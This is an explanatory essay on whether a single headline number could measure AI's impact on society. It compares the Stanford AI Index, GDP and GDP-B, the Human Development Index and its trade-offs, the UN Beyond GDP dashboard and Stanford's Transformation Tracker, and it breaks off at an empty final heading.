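# Can a single indicator track AI's impact on society?

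## What a headline indicator of AI's impact would have to measure

A headline indicator is the one number the public and policymakers use to judge a subject. For the economy it is gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. AI has no equivalent. Companies, universities and governments publish many measurements of AI, from investment to accidents caused by AI systems, but there is no agreement on which of them, if any, shows how much AI is changing society.

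The question has become more pressing in 2026 because the people who make decisions about AI lack the data they want. *We Must Act Now* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) reported that in July more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. "We are driving in the fog," said Tom Cunningham, one of the organisers and a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems. A month earlier, the Lab had launched *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a public platform for economic data on AI, acknowledging that "we lack timely, trusted ways to measure" what AI is doing to work and productivity.

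Some publishers already offer a single figure. *The AI Overlord Index, November 2026* (2026), published by Bureau of AI, a website on AI governance, puts "how far AI has taken over" at 40.5 out of 100 and projects that human control will end in December 2031. Although the score rose by 0.8 points in October, the projected date moved later by a month. The index is poor evidence about AI, but it suggests there is an audience for a single number.

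### Stanford's AI Index

The AI Index, the best-known effort to measure AI, dates from 2017. In *Towards the AI Index* (2017), Yoav Shoham asked whether AI would raise productivity and lengthen lives, or eliminate jobs and concentrate wealth, and argued that the public conversation needed a factual basis. According to Jonathan Puerta Pereira's *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes*, which compares nine such efforts, the index's original dimensions were the volume of AI activity, technological progress and societal impact.

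*The 2017 AI Index Report* (Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2017), the first edition, covered activity and technology but had no section on societal impact. It tallied conference attendance and venture capital, and tracked how well computers could understand images or prove theorems. Its experimental AI Vibrancy Index combined trends in academia and industry into one measure of how lively the field was. Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017) nevertheless likened the project to GDP and the S&P 500 stock index. The project's 18 or more measures, which included course enrolments, job openings and the frequency of search terms, showed how busy the field was but very little about how AI affected people's lives.

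The current edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), is the ninth and much broader, with chapters on research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. Although it is called an index, it has no overall score. Its co-chairs, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, write that "the data does not point in a single direction." According to the introduction, the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact is struggling to keep pace with the technology.

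### From chips to welfare

The measurements in the AI Index can be sorted along a chain of five links. Companies spend money and buy chips (inputs) to build systems that can do certain things (capability). People and organisations start using the systems (adoption), which changes their work, safety and institutions (effects) and leaves people better or worse off (welfare). The 2026 edition has at least one figure for every link.

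| Link | A figure from Stanford HAI | Candidate headline number |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the US in 2025 | Computing power |
| Capability | A rise from 60% to nearly 100% of the human baseline in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | Capability scores; job exposure |
| Adoption | 53% population adoption of generative AI within three years | None |
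| Effects | 362 documented AI incidents, up from 233 in 2024 | Incident counts |
| Welfare | $172 billion a year in estimated value to US consumers | None |

The right-hand column lists the four most commonly proposed indicators. Computing power, or compute, is an input. Capability scores record how AI systems perform on tests. Job exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. It belongs with capability, because an occupation can be highly exposed before anyone in it has used AI. Incident counts reach the fourth link, but they cover only recorded harms. Three of the four indicators therefore stop short of adoption, and none reaches welfare.

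The links do not always move together. The United States attracted more than 23 times as much private AI investment as China in 2025, yet it ranked 24th in the world for adoption of generative AI, at 28.3%, far behind Singapore (61%) and the United Arab Emirates (64%). The success rate of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, rose from 12% to about 66% on a test of ordinary computer work, while Stanford HAI still found agent deployment in single digits across nearly all business functions. Part of the explanation is delay. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a 2019 workshop of more than 150 experts, where the economist Erik Brynjolfsson stressed how long organisations take to change their processes and see gains in productivity. Dan Rock also pointed out there that AI costs a lot to build and little to run, so the amount invested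 may be a bad guide to the value produced.

Other researchers draw similar distinctions. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) proposes separate evaluations of a system's capability, people's interaction with it and its wider systemic impact. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes stages running from finance and infrastructure through capability to productivity, and treats societal outcomes as separate from productivity. It models those outcomes as a joint function of all the earlier stages and of governance, including who captures the benefits and who depends on outside suppliers. If that is right, a rise in any one stage is not enough to predict societal outcomes.

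### What makes a measure valid

In a review of European practice, Saisana and Tarantola (2002) describe indicators as pieces of information that summarise a system, often a compromise between scientific accuracy and reasonable cost. A proxy is a quantity that researchers can afford to measure, used in place of one that they cannot measure. A composite index combines several indicators into a single score by a formula. Its makers first put the components on a common scale (normalisation) and then decide how much each should count (its weight). A dashboard shows the same indicators together without combining them.

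All of these leave a gap between what somebody measured and what they wanted to know. Social scientists call the thing they want to know the construct, and construct validity is how well a measure captures its construct and nothing else. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) illustrates this with socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others. Researchers can't measure this directly, so they may use income as a proxy. Income works tolerably at the extremes, placing a chief executive above a barista, but it places an artist with a large fortune and a small income too low.

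One can draw four tests for any measure of AI's impact from their account. The first is coverage. Income leaves out wealth, education and occupation, and a measure that included jobs but left out health or politics would be incomplete in the same way.

The next test is whether the indicator agrees with other measures of the same construct. If income and a fuller measure of status rank people differently, for example, the disagreements show what income misses. But agreement is limited evidence, because several indicators may share the same bias, as Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) warn in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*.

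A measure should also not pick up things other than what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case where this failure harmed patients. Some American health systems chose patients for extra care with models that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Costs depend on access to care as well as on illness, and Black patients had run up different costs from white patients with the same needs. In one model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Counts of AI incidents have a similar problem, because the number recorded is the number that occurred multiplied by the share that somebody recorded. The rise from 233 to 362 recorded incidents, about 55%, could mean 55% more incidents, the same number of incidents with a 55% higher chance of being recorded, or a mixture of the two. Mukundan and colleagues make this point about epidemics, where case counts depend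 on both infection and detection. More data of the same kind does not separate the two, so somebody has to estimate the recording rate separately.

The last test is whether the measure predicts outcomes that were not used to build it. The health-cost models also failed this test, since Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. For an AI indicator, the test would be whether this year's number helps forecast outcomes such as next year's wages or hospital errors.

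An indicator that passed all four tests would still face a problem that statistics cannot solve. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, meaning that people have different and sometimes conflicting ideas of what it is, and they argue that many disputes over fairness formulas are disputes over values. "Impact on society" seems contested in the same way. Someone who cares most about cheap medical advice will want a different number from someone who cares most about entry-level jobs, and neither has made a measurement error. The problem is worst for a composite index because, as Mukundan and colleagues point out, the choice of weights defines what the index represents.

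### Tracking, comparing and triggering

Whether a headline indicator is good enough depends on what it is used for. People want one for at least three uses: to track change over time, to compare countries, and to help governments decide when to act.

An indicator can track AI's impact over time only if its definition stays the same. AI capability scores have trouble with this because researchers replace a test with a harder one once systems do well on it. Mishra and colleagues note that this makes long-term progress difficult to follow.

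An indicator used to compare countries must mean the same thing in each of them. Private investment is a sensible way to follow AI spending within the United States, but Stanford HAI cautions that it probably understates spending in China, where government funds also invest in AI. Much of the existing work on building indices is about comparing countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, for instance, covers composites that "compare and rank country performance". An index can compare countries well without measuring impact. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) compares the rules, government programmes and civil society activity that countries have in place for AI, but its methodology states that it measures neither the effectiveness of these measures nor the real-world impacts of AI systems.

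A trigger has to move early, before the damage is done or the opportunity has passed, and it has to be something governments will respond to. The economist Susan Athey, who opened the 2019 workshop, described the first requirement as a general problem of measurement. She said researchers cannot wait ten years for an outcome, so they need short-term measures that predict it. This is the best argument for using numbers from the start of the chain, such as compute and capability, which change before wages do. The record on the second requirement is discouraging. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) observes that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and saturated tests that their designers expected to last for years, and that no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

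### The world without AI

Even a measure that covered everything and suited its purpose would show only that society had changed. To show AI's impact, it would also need a comparison with what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe.

The trouble is easiest to see with an example. An economist relates firms' hiring to their use of AI, but the firms that use the most AI also happen to be cutting costs. Mukundan and colleagues set out the standard formula for the resulting error:

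b − β = γ × Cov(X, Z) / Var(X)

Here X is AI use and Z is cost-cutting. β is the effect of AI use on hiring when the economist accounts for cost-cutting, γ is the effect of cost-cutting on hiring, and b is the estimated effect of AI use when the economist leaves cost-cutting out. The estimate b equals β only if cost-cutting does not affect hiring or is uncorrelated with AI use. If cost-cutting reduces hiring and rises with AI use, b is too low, and the economist attributes to AI job losses that cost-cutting caused.

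A comparison group helps separate AI's effect from other causes. According to Stanford HAI, employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from 2024 while the number of older developers kept growing. That growth makes a general slump in software an unlikely cause. But something other than AI could still have hurt beginners in particular, since firms often stop hiring before they lay people off.

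A whole economy has no comparison group untouched by AI, so researchers compare it with its own past. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* describes the Transformation Tracker, a dashboard of 12 indicators of whether automation is producing explosive growth. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, typically from 1997, and simulates the range of values that would be normal afterwards. Recent values in the top 5% of that range count as strong evidence of transformation, and those between the 80th and 95th percentiles count as mild evidence. On 1 July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four mild and six neutral, and the lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

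The method is careful, but it compares the present with the past, not with a present without AI. One of the two strong results is capital's share of income, the part that goes to owners of machines, buildings and software instead of to workers. The lab notes that this share is continuing its historical upward trend. It scores as strong evidence because the simulation holds the trend flat from 2010. The lab chose this deliberately, so that a continuing trend counts as evidence of transformation. Treating the result as the effect of AI would therefore credit AI with a rise that began well before ChatGPT.

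Single-number proposals face the same limit. In *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)*, Rajah, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) score organisations from 0 to 1000 by combining how much and how recently people use AI with the complexity of the tasks and the autonomy of the systems. They present the score as a way to track how deeply AI is embedded in work, which is the adoption stage of the chain, and say that it is no substitute for a causal evaluation of productivity.

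### Three positions

People who accept most of this still disagree about whether to use a single indicator. Some think one number is worth having, even an imperfect one, because it can draw public attention as GDP has, and as the United Nations' Human Development Index has for health, schooling and income. Others think several indicators should be reported side by side, because AI's effects are too different to add up and an average would hide losses in one area behind gains in another. The most sceptical argue that headline numbers mainly serve the people who control them. They can point to Stanford HAI's acknowledgement that much of the data on AI comes from organisations with a stake in the technology's success.

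## The case for one number: GDP and the Human Development Index

People who want one number for AI usually accept that it would be crude, but they argue that a crude number that millions of people follow does more good than a long report that a few specialists read. If its definition stays fixed, anyone can compare this year with last year. It also makes governments easier to hold to account, because a minister can't pick out whichever of thirty indicators improved. Finally, whoever combines lost jobs and better medical diagnoses in one figure has to decide how much of one makes up for the other, and critics can then challenge that decision.

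GDP has served as a single summary number in economic debate since the 1940s, and the Human Development Index (HDI) has done the same in debates about poor countries since 1990. Both succeeded despite serious faults. The case for a single indicator of AI's impact depends on why they succeeded and whether the same reasons apply to AI.

### How GDP adds unlike things

A country produces haircuts, cars and legal advice, which nobody can add up directly. Statisticians get round this by multiplying the quantity of each final good or service (q) by its price (p) and adding the results:

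GDP = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

GDP weights goods and services by their prices. If a haircut costs $30 and a loaf of bread costs $3, one haircut counts as much as ten loaves. That ratio is meaningful because someone who buys both could have had ten more loaves instead of the last haircut and chose not to. The weights therefore come from buyers rather than a committee, although rich buyers influence prices more than poor ones.

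Price changes would also distort comparisons over time, so statisticians divide spending by a price index called a deflator to measure the quantity of output. If spending rises by 5% and prices rise by 3%, output has grown by about 2%.

The American forerunner of GDP dates from the Great Depression. According to *The Evolution of U.S. National Income Accounting* (2020), a history from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, Senator Robert La Follette believed that more federal spending would help end the slump, but the government did not have the information it needed to decide where to spend the money. A shortage of data had already made planning difficult in the First World War. In 1932 a Senate resolution from La Follette asked for estimates of national income. The US Department of Commerce brought in the economist Simon Kuznets to plan and supervise the work, and published the estimates in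 *National Income, 1929-32* (1934). *GDP 5.0* (Warin and Elimam, 2025) describes how John Maynard Keynes and his colleagues in Britain used national accounts during the Second World War to estimate how much the country could produce for the war effort.

Kuznets warned in the 1934 report that a country's welfare could "scarcely be inferred" from its national income. Prime Economics' *Origins of National Income* quotes his examples of how people misused the figure. They assumed that if national income fell by 30%, welfare had fallen by 30% too, or that a nation with twice the income of another was twice as well off. Kuznets thought such statements could be true only with "a host of 'ifs'".

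Despite the warning, politicians and the public came to treat rising GDP as prosperity itself, according to Warin and Elimam. Defenders of headline numbers can fairly answer that GDP measures something real and that the mistake lies in how people read it, but people would read an AI indicator in the same way. If a score of AI's impact rose from 20 to 40, many would conclude that AI was changing their lives twice as much, even if the score came with a note against reading it that way.

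### What happens to AI in GDP

Could GDP itself serve as the headline indicator for AI? If AI transforms the economy, output should show it eventually. There are three difficulties.

GDP counts a free chatbot at a price of zero, so its use adds nothing to the total, however many people rely on it. GDP does include the data centres the company builds and the subscriptions other customers buy. Free services can even lower GDP. If a family stops paying a translator $200 and uses a free chatbot instead, GDP falls by $200 until the family spends the money on something else. If the translation is as good, the family is no worse off, but the translator may be.

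Changes in quality are even harder to measure. Suppose a household pays $20 a month for an AI subscription both this year and last year, but this year's system does twice as much. If statisticians treat the two systems as the same product, measured output stays the same. If they judge the new one to be twice as good, they halve its price in the deflator, and measured output doubles. The growth rate therefore depends on their judgement of how much better the system has become.

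GDP is also slow to reflect technological change. In *Measuring AI’s economic impact* (2025), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle calls GDP growth a lagging indicator of structural change at best. She points out that steam power and electricity took decades to register in official statistics, and that even then the measured income gains were surprisingly modest. Digital technology nearly doubled American productivity growth to 2.5% in the second half of the 1990s, but many of the investments behind that increase had been made years earlier.

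Coyle also wrote, in October 2025, that some of the most basic facts about AI were missing or incomplete, such as how many companies used it, in which sectors and for what. She compares our position with that of the Victorians, who learned more about railways and the telegraph from Charles Dickens and George Eliot than from official statistics. She wants data collected on energy use, shifts in the labour market, data use, adoption of AI agents, how people spend their time, and how firms organise themselves. Her argument counts against GDP as an early signal, but it doesn't lead to a better single number. It also leaves GDP a role as a late check. If AI does multiply output, as some of its developers expect, GDP is one of the few figures that would be hard to dispute.

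### Putting a price on free services

One way to repair GDP is to estimate prices for things that have none. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and colleagues (2025) propose this in *GDP-B*, where the B stands for benefits. They ask people how much money they would accept to give up a free service for a period, and use the answers as prices. To encourage serious answers, they make the choice real for some randomly chosen participants, who must give up the service and receive the money.

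The study estimates that including Facebook's benefits would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to growth in the United States. In an economy that grows by about 2% a year, that is a noticeable contribution from one free website. The study also covers smartphone cameras, where GDP misses improvements in quality. When people use a phone instead of buying a separate camera, the lost sale can lower GDP even though they take better pictures.

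Collis and Brynjolfsson applied the same idea to generative AI in a 2025 article in the *Wall Street Journal*. On average, users said they would want $98 to go without it for a month. With about 82 million adult users in the United States, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year, far more than AI companies earned from those users. Stanford HAI's $172 billion estimate is more recent.

This measure is the nearest thing to a GDP for AI's effects. It is in dollars, researchers can repeat it every year, and it rises when a free service gets better. However, it counts only what users think they gain, so it leaves out the losses of a freelance illustrator whose work goes to an image generator or a person deceived by a scammer using a cloned voice.

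GDP-B can also misstate how a product affects its users. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues (2023) asked American college students about TikTok. On average, the students wanted $59 to leave it for four weeks while their friends stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, including themselves, to leave. GDP-B would count the $59 as a benefit, although the $28 suggests that the students would have preferred a world without TikTok. The same could happen with AI wherever people use it because others do. A student may want a lot of money to give up a chatbot while classmates keep theirs, and still wish that nobody had one.

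### Ul Haq, Sen and a "vulgar" number

Critics of GDP have proposed alternatives, the most successful of which is the Human Development Index (HDI). The Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq launched it in 1990 with the first *Human Development Report* of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). He wanted governments to judge development by how people lived as well as what they produced.

Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher whose ideas lay behind the report, helped to design the index but doubted that it was a good idea. In an essay for the 1999 edition, he recalled thinking that one crude number could not capture such a complicated reality. Ul Haq replied that they needed a measure "of the same level of vulgarity as GNP" (gross national product, the close relative of GDP that most people then used). It had to be a single number, but one that took more account of social life. Ul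 Haq thought readers would treat a table of separate social indicators with respect and then go back to using GNP.

Sen changed his mind. "Mahbub got this exactly right," he wrote, because the HDI got people interested in the detailed tables and analysis in the rest of the report. His endorsement carries some weight because he was admitting that his own objection had been mistaken. But he defended the index as a way into that larger body of evidence and did not claim that it could replace it.

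A single number can attract public attention, as this month's headlines in India show. The latest Human Development Index puts India at 0.700, exactly the threshold for UNDP's "high human development" group, and Hindustan Times' *India enters high human development category of UNDP for first time* (2026) reports that the health minister welcomed the result. Shen's *China enters very high human development group* (2026), in the *Global Times*, reported that China was the first country to climb from the low group to the very high one. A table of school enrolment would probably not have prompted either story.

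### How the HDI works

The HDI has three parts: health, education and income. UNDP first puts each on a scale from 0 to 1 by setting a minimum and a maximum, which it calls goalposts:

index = (actual value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give these goalposts and the reasons for them.

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
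| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years | No country in the 20th century fell below 20; 85 is a realistic target for many |
| Expected schooling of children | 0 years | 18 years | 18 years is equivalent to a master's degree in most countries |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 15 years | The projected maximum for 2025 |
| Income per person | $100 | $75,000 | Very poor economies have much unrecorded production; income above the maximum does not raise the score |

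Income is gross national income per person, in dollars adjusted for differences in prices between countries. UNDP uses its logarithm, because an extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. It averages the two schooling indices into one education index. The HDI is then the geometric mean of the three parts:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

India's figures for 2025 show how this works. Bhagatkar (2026), in *India Enters the High Human Development Group at 0.700*, an article by an Indian politician, gives them as a life expectancy of 72.5 years, 13 expected and 7.3 average years of schooling, and an income of $10,332. With the goalposts above:

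- Health: (72.5 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 0.808
- Education: (13/18 + 7.3/15) / 2 = 0.604
- Income: (ln 10,332 − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100) = 0.701
- HDI: (0.808 × 0.604 × 0.701)^(1/3) = 0.699

The published value is 0.700, and rounding in the inputs is enough to explain the difference. But the change that made the news was also only one thousandth. Makhana Mornings' *India’s Human Development Index hits 0.700, rank unchanged* (2026) reports that India's score was 0.699 a year earlier and that the country stayed 127th of 193. Life in India had hardly changed in that year, but the score had reached 0.700.

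Comparing HDI values over time also takes care, because UNDP revises past figures. Last year's report gave India 0.685 for 2023, but Bhagatkar notes that UNDP's revised series now gives 0.692. That revision is seven times as large as India's gain in 2025. UNDP publishes the recalculated series so that readers can compare years on one basis. An AI index whose components changed every year would lose the main advantage of an index, comparability over time, unless its makers also recalculated past values.

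In a consistent series, even a small change can be informative. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) finds that the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, against about 0.005 a year before 2020. At the current pace, the world will reach the "very high" group in about 2060 instead of about 2030. Anyone can roughly check the later date, since the global score is 0.764 and the group starts at 0.800, so a gain of 0.001 a year would take 36 years. Stalled progress is easier to debate when it has a date attached.

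### What the formula says a year of life is worth

Until 2010, UNDP used the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of the three parts. A country could then make up for a loss in health with an equal gain on the income index, however bad its health already was. For example, a country scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and a country scoring 0.7 on all three parts would both average 0.7. UNDP switched to the geometric mean because it did not want the three parts to be perfect substitutes. The geometric mean leaves the balanced country at 0.7 and lowers the other to 0.62.

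As a side effect, the change altered how the HDI values longevity. Any index that combines life expectancy and income implies a value for a year of life, which is the extra income that would keep a country's score the same if people lived one year less. Martin Ravallion, then the head of development research at the World Bank, calculated in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) that the new HDI valued a year of life at $0.51 per person in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that shortened average life in Zimbabwe by a year and raised income by 52 cents per person would therefore have raised the country's HDI.

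The exchange rate follows from the formula in a few steps. Because the HDI multiplies its parts, the score stays the same when a percentage fall in one part matches a percentage rise in another. If life expectancy is L, losing a year lowers the health index by a fraction 1/(L − 20). If income is Y, gaining a dollar raises the income index by a fraction 1/(Y × ln(Y/100)). Setting the two changes equal gives:

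value of one year = Y × ln(Y/100) / (L − 20)

The country figures in UNDP's *Human Development Index and its components* (2025) show what this implies under the present goalposts.

| Country, 2023 | Income per person | Life expectancy | Implied value of one year | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Sudan | $688 | 57.6 | $35 | 5% |
| Zimbabwe | $3,511 | 62.8 | $292 | 8% |
| India | $9,047 | 72.0 | $784 | 9% |
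| United States | $73,650 | 79.3 | $8,200 | 11% |

The HDI no longer puts an absurdly low value of 51 cents on an extra year of life in Zimbabwe. That figure arose because Zimbabwe's recorded income in the 2010 report, $176, was just above the $163 minimum that UNDP then used, and the formula's logarithmic income term falls to zero at the minimum. But a year of life in the United States still counts for over 230 times as much as one in South Sudan, although American incomes are only about 107 times as high. In Norway or Singapore, where income is above the $75,000 maximum, extra income no longer raises the score, so it cannot offset a lost year of life.

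Francisco Rodríguez defended the index for UNDP, and Ravallion (2010) describes his arguments in a reply, *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*. Rodríguez held that money values were irrelevant to the HDI and that it was even "incorrect" to calculate them. He also suggested that the low dollar values for a year of life in poor countries came from the way the index treats income. An extra dollar adds more to the index in a poor country, so a year of life is worth fewer dollars there even if the index values life equally everywhere.

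That second argument is only part of the explanation, as we can see by leaving dollars out. In the 2023 data, an extra year of life expectancy adds about 0.0053 to the United States' score and 0.0034 to South Sudan's. With the same goalposts and an arithmetic mean, it would add 0.0051 to both. So the geometric mean does give less weight to longevity where people are worst off, as Ravallion argued. He was also right that Rodríguez could not consistently dismiss trade-offs as irrelevant while praising the new formula for allowing imperfect substitution, since substitution is a trade-off.

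The new index has the opposite problem with schooling. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that it values extra schooling at many times its economic return, and proposed an alternative, a generalisation of the old HDI, with more acceptable trade-offs. A later paper in the *Review of Income and Wealth*, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, agrees that the alternative has more sensible trade-offs but finds that the HDI produces more sensible rankings. It sketches a further index meant to avoid both faults. A formula can therefore rank countries sensibly while implying unreasonable priorities for individual countries.

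The episode qualifies one of the claims for a single number, because a headline indicator does not force its makers to state their trade-offs. Ravallion points out that the *Human Development Reports* had never explicitly discussed theirs. The trade-offs became open to argument because UNDP published the formula and all the data, so anyone could recalculate the index. An AI score with a secret formula, or with components that only a company can see, would have the HDI's influence, but outsiders could not recalculate it and challenge its trade-offs.

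### Which of these conditions hold for AI

GDP and the HDI both began with someone who had a use for them. La Follette wanted to plan spending, and ul Haq wanted to displace GNP. Many people want a number for AI's impact, but they want it for different purposes, and there is no established figure to displace.

GDP uses prices to combine different goods and services into one number. An "AI GDP" would need another method, because many of the effects that people care about most, such as a flood of fake news or a government's dependence on foreign suppliers, have no price. The HDI managed without prices because it had few parts and nearly everyone agrees that longer lives, more schooling and higher incomes are good. There is no such agreement about AI. If more teenagers talk to chatbots every day, or more companies replace junior staff with agents, some people will want the score to go up and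 others will want it to go down.

The lack of data is a smaller obstacle, because money and effort can overcome it. National statistical offices in almost every country collect the inputs to GDP and the HDI every year, using common definitions. Much of the information about AI belongs to AI companies. But national accounts didn't exist either until governments decided to pay for them, and surveys of AI use cost little by comparison.

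The hardest condition to meet is the comparison with a world without AI. GDP and the HDI never needed a comparison of this kind. UNDP has never published how much of India's HDI of 0.700 is due to electricity, and it would struggle to calculate that.

GDP-B comes closest to meeting this condition because people who name a price for giving up a chatbot are comparing life with it to life without it. But each person imagines only their own loss of access, while employers, schools and friends all go on using AI. GDP-B is therefore a reasonable basis for a headline figure on what AI is worth to the people who use it, provided that nobody presents that figure as AI's impact on society.

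## The case for several indicators side by side

People who prefer a dashboard usually concede that a single number attracts more attention, but they argue that AI's effects differ in kind and that adding them up discards information decision-makers need. If AI finds more cancers early and also puts translators out of work, the health minister and the labour minister each need their own figure, and an average would help neither.

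### Speed and fuel

The best-known statement of this view is in a 2009 report on better measures of economic performance and social progress. French president Nicolas Sarkozy had asked the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi to lead the commission that wrote it. The report compares a country to a car. A meter that added the car's speed to its remaining fuel would not help the driver, who needs to see the two separately. A total of 100 could mean 90 km/h with 10 litres left or 60 km/h with 40 litres left, and only the first driver needs to refuel soon.

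The commission used the comparison to separate present well-being from sustainability, meaning whether later generations can live as well. According to Insee, the French statistics office, plenty of dashboards already existed, but many mixed too many indicators of too many kinds. The commission asked for fewer indicators in a more logical order but did not draw up a definitive list. In 2018 the chairs of a follow-up group at the OECD wrote that "no single metric will ever provide a good measure" of a country's health, even if one looks only at the economy.

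The commission did not reject summary numbers altogether, which makes Sen's involvement easier to reconcile with his 1999 essay, where he had endorsed ul Haq's case for a single vulgar number. It recommended that statistical offices publish the data others would need to build several different indices of the quality of life. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Quality of life assessment is too important to be left to economists* calls this the commission's most important recommendation. It also argues that the report's weakest feature is its failure to connect well-being with sustainability, which the commission defended with the car comparison.

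### The UN's 31 indicators

The United Nations has now taken up the same argument. In May 2025 the Secretary-General appointed the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, whose members include Stiglitz, to recommend indicators that could complement GDP. Its report, *Counting What Counts* (2026), proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators. Five cover peace, human rights and the planet, and 14 cover current well-being, from healthy life expectancy to loneliness. Six cover inequality and poverty, and six cover what future well-being depends on, such as trust and natural resources. Nearly half come from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which means many countries already collect them.

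The group uses AI to illustrate why GDP is not enough. AI may bring much faster productivity growth, but it may also bring mass unemployment and new weapons, and the group thinks it "myopic" to judge AI by its contribution to GDP alone. Yet the group's own dashboard would be a poor way to follow AI. Figures for several of the indicators are published two to four years late on average, so the latest available today would cover 2022 to 2024, and ChatGPT only came out in November 2022. The group also deliberately measured only outcomes and left out the causes of well-being, including technology, so the dashboard would record a rise in loneliness but not show whether AI was responsible.

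The group acknowledges the main drawback of a dashboard, which is that it "cannot clearly indicate whether a country is better off in aggregate terms" when some indicators improve and others get worse. It therefore recommends developing a few headline indicators as well, but its members could not agree on any. They describe two options. One takes household income per person and raises or lowers it according to how a country's inequality compares with a fixed global median. The other also reduces the figure for poor results in areas such as health and the environment, but for most of these areas, nobody yet has good estimates of how much income people would trade for an improvement.

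Governments have not agreed on this either. A paper sent to member states in September, based on more than 160 submissions, found opinion divided among having no headline number, a few headline numbers, and one composite index (United Nations, 2026). Talks resumed on 10 November and should lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution.

### Stanford's twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker, launched in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker, has a much narrower purpose than the UN's dashboard. Its twelve indicators are meant to detect explosive growth, in which machines do so much of the work that a shortage of people no longer limits output. The Lab uses several indicators "to avoid excess sensitivity to a single indicator".

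Its starting point was a 2021 paper by the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus, who asked whether an "economic singularity" was approaching, a point after which improvements in computing and AI feed on one another and growth speeds up sharply. Nordhaus proposed six tests and concluded that the singularity was not near. The Lab kept three of them: faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for capital, and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock. It dropped the other three for these reasons:

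- **How easily capital replaces labour.** Nordhaus looked for capital and labour to be gross substitutes, meaning that firms can swap them so easily that cheaper machines raise capital's share of income. The Lab found it too difficult to maintain timely, consistent estimates.
- **The ratio of capital to output.** Nordhaus expected it to rise. The Lab thinks it could move either way, because firms may install a great many machines before output responds, but each machine may later produce more and more.
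- **Productivity growth that national accounts miss.** Nobody publishes regular estimates. The Lab hopes to add this test later, using its GDP-B project.

This dashboard leaves out two of the three because the data were poor, so like most indices it partly reflects what is easy to measure. Losing the test of unrecorded productivity matters because the benefits of free chatbots would appear there.

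The Lab added other tests, including energy use and real interest rates, to the three that survived. Interest rates are on the list because people who expect to be much richer soon will save only if they earn a high return. Two more indicators measure how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital instead of workers, across the product's whole supply chain. If that share reached 100% in some industry, machines would be making machines without human labour.

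| Indicator | The Lab's reading | Grade, 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Around its historical average | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) | No break from recent levels | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | No break from recent levels | Neutral |
| Real interest rate | High, but not decisively | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Still on its long upward trend | Strong |
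| Capital's share in electronics, with suppliers | Flat or slightly falling | Neutral |
| Highest capital share in any industry, with suppliers | Flat, below an earlier peak | Neutral |
| Computing equipment as a share of business equipment | Back to its level of the early 2000s | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Rising since the pandemic | Mild |
| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | Still on its long upward trend | Strong |
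| Energy consumption growth | Around its historical average | Neutral |
| Electricity generation growth | Slightly up | Mild |

The Lab grades each indicator by comparing it with simulations that assume its trend went flat after 2010 and that reflect how long unusually high or low values tend to last. For each simulation, the Lab generates an artificial history, refits its model to that history and then continues the history past 2019. The refitting allows for error in the original trend estimate. The Lab then checks where the indicator's real average over the past year falls among the simulated averages. A result in the top 5% counts as strong evidence, one in the next 15% as mild evidence, one in the lowest 20% as contradictory evidence, and anything in between as neutral.

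Even if nothing had changed since 2010, each indicator would have a one-in-five chance of scoring mild or strong, so about 2.4 of the twelve would do so by chance, and about 2.4 would be graded contradictory. In July the Lab graded six as mild or strong and none as contradictory, which looks like more than luck. But both strong grades, including the one for capital's share, come from trends that began long before ChatGPT. The tracker therefore gives better evidence that the economy is moving in the direction Nordhaus described than that AI is the cause.

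### What one figure would have hidden

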